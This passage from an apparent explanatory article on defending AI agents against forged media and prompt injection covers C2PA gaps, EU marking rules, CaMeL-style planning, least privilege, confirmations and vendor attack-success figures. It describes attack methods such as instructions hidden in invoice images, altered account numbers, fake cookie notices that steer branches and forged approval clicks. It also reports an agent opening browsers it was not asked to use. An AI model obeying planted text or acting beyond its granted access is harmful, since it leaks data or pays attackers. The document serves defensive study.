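Even the narrower guarantees have gaps. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed the C2PA specifications and tested widely used checking programs. They found that an attacker could replace a file's timestamp without detection, and that the signature did not protect some information, such as the location recorded by a Google Pixel 10 Pro.

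In another case, somebody made a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checking program still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. An agent would have accepted or rejected the picture depending on which program its developer had chosen.

Genuine files can also fail. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although nobody had changed it. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. Young and colleagues are more optimistic, provided that the signing is done in a secure environment and a watermark backs up the record. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in the standard's success,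 but its report also warns that cameras without secure hardware can't provide high-confidence results.

Most files have no signed record, so a missing one is only weak evidence that a file is hostile. Suppose 2% of harmless files have a record and no hostile ones do. A missing record then multiplies the odds that a file is hostile by 1/0.98, or about 1.02. If 95% of harmless files had one, the factor would be 20. Signed records could therefore become much more useful as more people adopt them, and sooner where one organisation can require them. For example, an insurer could ask customers to take photographs in its own app, which signs them immediately, and treat any other picture with more caution.

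Signed records might also help retrieval systems, which could favor documents signed by known publishers. An ordinary web page's address already identifies the site, so signatures would help most with pictures and PDFs that other sites have copied. An attacker can sign files too, so trust in signed content depends on trust in the signer, a point Young and colleagues also make.

This approach seems promising but untested. It would not have stopped the false hot dog ranking, because no established publisher had covered the subject. It would not catch a company's misleading study of its own product either, since the company's signature would be valid. Small publishers who don't sign their work might also disappear from the answers, however accurate that work is.

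### The EU's marking duties

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put a machine-readable mark on the sound, images, video and text those systems generate or manipulate, so that they can be detected as artificial. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date for new systems and December 2 for those already on the market. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, confirmed on December 2 that the grace period had ended. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

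A voluntary code of practice suggests how to comply. The European Commission published the final version on June 10 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code asks for both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for news media, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the metadata requirements. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that EU bodies are still working on common technical standards for the marks (*欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026).

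The law exempts companies from marking source code, the results of standard editing that AI merely assists, and output that passes only between machines and that no person will see. Some of the material that agents exchange with each other may therefore legally carry no mark.

The duty to mark AI-generated content falls on the companies that provide AI systems, but an attacker can run an open model that adds no marks or try to remove another system's marks. The threat of fines is unlikely to deter someone who is already committing fraud. Many attacks on agents need no generated content, because the attacker can type the planted text. The marks are more likely to catch a careless fraudster who makes a fake receipt with a mainstream service and sends the file unchanged.

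## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Every detector described so far misses some attacks, so developers should assume that an agent will sometimes accept a fake as real. The harm then depends on what the agent can do, which developers can limit even if nothing detects the fake.

### Planning before reading

One approach, known since 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern, splits the agent into two language models. A planning model takes the user's request and chooses the actions. A quarantined model processes the emails, web pages and pictures but has no tools, so it can't act on a stranger's instruction in them, even though the instruction may mislead it.

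CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, develops this idea into a complete system. Separating the models isn't enough, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends CaMeL, explains, because an attacker may still alter the data that goes into a correctly chosen action. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from. It works as follows:

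1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, in a restricted version of the Python language. The program fixes which tools will run, in what order and under what conditions.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted file, the interpreter gives the file to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as a date or a price.
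4. The interpreter stores the value with tags that record its sources and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The planning model never sees the file, so nothing in the file can add a step to the plan.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay today's invoice from a heating company if it comes to less than £500. The planning model writes a program that finds the email, gets the total and the account number from the attached image, and, if the total is below the limit, pays it to that account.

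Suppose an invoice image contains small print, added by an attacker, that asks the agent to send out the company's customer list. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the invoice also chooses the next action, so it might obey. In CaMeL, the request can affect only the values that the quarantined model returns. The list isn't sent because no line of the program sends it. This holds whether the request is readable text or an adversarial perturbation.

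But if the attacker replaces the account number without planting an instruction, the program runs as written and pays the attacker. The tags can help here if somebody has written a suitable policy.

| Value | Source | What a policy could require |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | User's request | Nothing more |
| Account number | Invoice image | A match with the company's supplier records |
| Total | Invoice image | A match with the original order |

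Restricting the agent to paying known accounts would block a payment to the false account number. It would also block payment of any new supplier's first invoice until somebody added the supplier's account, and that person might copy the number from the same forged invoice.

A false total is harder to stop. Totals normally come from invoices, so a policy that rejected any total taken from an invoice would block nearly every payment. If an attacker changes a £180 bill to £480, the payment still passes the £500 test. Comparing the bill with the original order would reveal the change, but many household bills have no order.

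CaMeL also assumes that the request came from the user. If a cloned voice or a second speaker supplied it, the planning model would plan the attacker's task, and CaMeL would treat that task as legitimate at every later step.

### Planning for an unseen screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied this design to computer-use agents, even though such agents normally look at the screen before every action. Their paper, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that many screens are predictable enough to plan for in advance. The planning model writes a program with a branch for each predicted situation. At each step, the quarantined model describes the screen, a second check compares the description with a condition such as "a cookie notice is visible", and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

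The programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark whose agents use well-defined tools such as a calendar. About half of each program consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses.

The team tested the design on OSWorld with three models that read the screen. The table covers only tasks that each model had completed without the defence.

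| Screen-reading model | Tasks | Completed with one plan | Completed with the best of five plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 42% | 65% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28% | 57% |

The paper's abstract gives the 57% figure, but users would get something closer to the 28%. The best-of-five results depend on having a way to pick out the plan that worked, and an agent can't book five flights and keep the best one. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the defence, since the unprotected models would probably fail some of these tasks on a second try.

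For UI-TARS, the paper reports a 19% improvement over the unprotected agent on the whole benchmark. That figure compares the best of three plans, which completed 29.0% of tasks, with the unprotected agent, which completed 24.4%. With one plan, the share works out to about 22%. That loss is still impressively small, probably because a much stronger model did the planning. The choice of planner mattered a lot. On 17 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on 12 and the next best of nine planners on 10.

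The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Fides, a related design that calls the planner again at every step, used almost 30 times as many.

Some tasks can't be done this way. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following a forum post, the planning model can't write down the steps because it isn't allowed to read them. All of RedTeamCUA's cases are like this.

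### Steering the agent down the wrong branch

CaMeL also loses most of its policies when the agent works through a screen. Policies work for a call that sends a certain file to a certain address, but not for a click at a certain position, because the same click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues therefore left the policies out.

An attacker still can't add actions to the plan, but can give the agent false information that leads it to choose a harmful branch. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for dismissing such notices, so the quarantined model finds the fake one and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site.

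Two further checks had limited success. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped the attack on some advertisements but not on others. Checking with a second vision-language model worked poorly because that model was also poor at distinguishing fake notices from real ones. An attacker with the quarantined model's weights could compute changes to an advertisement that got past even the strictest version of this check. The second model also raised token use to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent.

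The design still makes serious attacks harder. Nearly every browsing plan has a step for cookie notices, and an attacker can misuse that step with one false answer. To redirect a bank transfer, an attacker would have to predict a much more specific plan and might have to falsify several answers consistently.

### Least privilege

A simpler way to limit the damage is least privilege, giving a program only the access its task requires. Users often misjudge how much access an agent has. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 to find out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar, then walking away from the computer. A few minutes later, the agent was opening windows in Firefox and then Safari. Willison, a programmer, had not told it to use a browser and had been fairly sure that it couldn't control one.

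Nobody was attacking the agent in that case, but an attacker who took it over would have had the same access, including to any website where the browser was logged in.

To steal private data, an attacker needs an agent that can read the data, encounters the attacker's material, and can send something out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. A company could have one agent search the web without any logins and another read the mailbox without permission to send anything.

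The invoice agent is harder to restrict, because it needs both a mailbox and a way to pay. A £500 limit on each payment helps, but without a daily limit, ten forged invoices could still cost almost £5,000.

Ordinary permissions are also coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email at all, a planted instruction can make it leak data in a plausible message. CaMeL's policies are finer because they can allow emails to a supplier but block any that contain data the supplier may not read.

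### Asking the user

Many agents ask for approval before they do something risky. The benefit depends on whether the user reads the request. In RedTeamCUA, OpenAI's Operator completed four times as many attacks when the simulated user approved everything.

People heed some security warnings but ignore many others. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when they installed an app. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, but only about a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. The design of the warnings and the number of false alarms probably affect which ones people heed.

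An agent that takes 41 actions per task can't reasonably ask the user about each one. It makes more sense to ask only about actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. Foerster and colleagues suggest that users could inspect the plan before it runs, which would reduce the number of questions to one, but few users would read a plan with 213 lines of code and 40 branches.

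If a deceived model writes the confirmation question, the user may see only "Pay the heating invoice?" Software should instead fill in the actual payment details, such as "Pay £480 to an account you have never paid before?"

An attacker may also bypass the agent's question to the user. A flaw in Claude for Chrome let another extension forge a user's click, because the agent never checked whether the click was real. Constantin reports that Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high severity by default and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", a mode in which the agent could read a user's email without any visible prompt. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could leak data with no action by the user.

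### Confirming through a second channel

Asking the user to approve an action on another device makes the approval much harder to forge. European payment rules require something similar for most online payments. The payer sees the amount and the recipient, and the approval is valid only for that combination. If an attacker has taken over the agent's browser, the user can still see on their phone where the money is going.

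Checking the payment details on a phone doesn't help if the invoice was false from the start. The phone displays the attacker's account number, which matches the one on the invoice. The user needs a source that didn't come from the attacker, such as the supplier's phone number from an earlier contract. Calling the number on the invoice wouldn't work, since the attacker could have changed that too.

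An agent that needs a phone call to confirm every bill saves little time, so a company could require a call only for a new or changed account or an unusually large total. Most monthly bills would then go through without a call.

A system can also check the result of an action. Xu and colleagues argue that a voice agent should observe the result, compare it with what the user intended, correct any mismatch and report the outcome. They stress that carrying out a tool call doesn't prove it had the intended effect. For the invoice, the agent could read the bank's record and tell the user that £480 went to a new account. This helps most if the bank holds the first payment to a new recipient for a day, so there is still time to cancel it.

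### Training models to rank instructions

The defences above assume that the model can be fooled. Developers also try to make that less likely by training models to follow the instruction hierarchy. They create conversations in which a low-ranking source, such as a web page, contradicts a higher one, such as the user, and reward the model for obeying the higher one. The training also needs harmless material that only looks like an instruction, or the model may learn to ignore things the user wanted it to read.

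This training works better against direct attacks than indirect ones. According to Cross, OpenAI reported on October 7 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect ones. About one in 10,000 direct attacks therefore succeeded, compared with about one in 35 indirect attacks. The indirect rate matters more for an agent that reads strangers' pages.

Ranking also gives no clear answer when a user uploads an image of an invoice and asks the model to deal with it. The image is part of the user's message, but a stranger wrote the invoice.

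### The developers' own figures

Developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that accompany its release. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's cards, gives these attack success rates for three models from early 2026. The computer-use figures are for a single attempt, with the models reasoning at length before acting.

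| Model | Computer use | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% | 0% |

The safeguards are additional protections around the model. They made a large difference for the two older models, so a developer who uses a model without the safeguards can't rely on the figures in the last column.

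Attackers succeeded much more often when they could try repeatedly. According to VentureBeat, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200 without safeguards, and reached 57.1% after 200 with them. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 98% after 20 attempts. The slower rise suggests that attacks succeeded early in some scenarios and almost always failed in others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

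Claude Opus 5, released in July, did better still. Anthropic reported that, in tests of agents' safety, it improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. They succeeded 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. These models are no longer the newest, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17.

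Some of these tests do let the attacker adapt. Anthropic describes an internal attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to work against its browser extension. This is much more demanding than testing against a fixed list of attacks, but it may miss techniques that nobody at the company has thought of. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, shows the value of adaptive testing. In it, adaptive attackers defeated most of twelve published defences.

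Images and sound receive less attention. One of Anthropic's cards has separate sections on adaptive attacks against coding, computer use and browser use, but none on attacks through images or audio. Computer-use tests involve screenshots, so they cover words on a screen, but a developer can't tell from a combined figure how the model would handle an altered photograph or a recording like those in AudioHijack.

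Independent results suggest that the difference matters. Chen and colleagues used text in images to trigger unwanted tool calls in at least 47% of cases on each of the three commercial models they tested. Their attacker could practise on the same model with the same question, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. But a low browser score alone would have given a developer little reason to expect such a high rate.

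### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. It said the problem differs from SQL injection, in which an attacker disguises a database command as data, because a language model can't keep commands and data separate as a database can. The centre advised developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit their effects. OpenAI also acknowledged that month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

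No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. This is the best evidence for a more optimistic view, and The Decoder suggested in its headline that the model may have solved the problem for browsers. However, the result is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 2.3%, and criminals will choose their own scenarios. Training has made successful attacks much rarer, but it does not guarantee that the next one will fail.

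Foerster and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee. They argue that an attacker can't introduce an action the planning model didn't write, however badly the quarantined model is fooled. This is consistent with the National Cyber Security Centre's view, because the model is still vulnerable and the surrounding software limits the consequences.

With this design, an agent completes only 28% of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could otherwise complete, so few customers would accept it for general use today. Foerster and colleagues expect that share to rise as planning models improve, which seems reasonable given how much the choice of planner affected their results. A company could adopt the design sooner for routine work with well-defined tools, such as paying invoices, where plans are short and software can check each payment against a policy.

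Better planning won't correct false information. Foerster and colleagues accept that any defence a computer-use agent has against it will be probabilistic, so some forged notices and altered account numbers will still get through.
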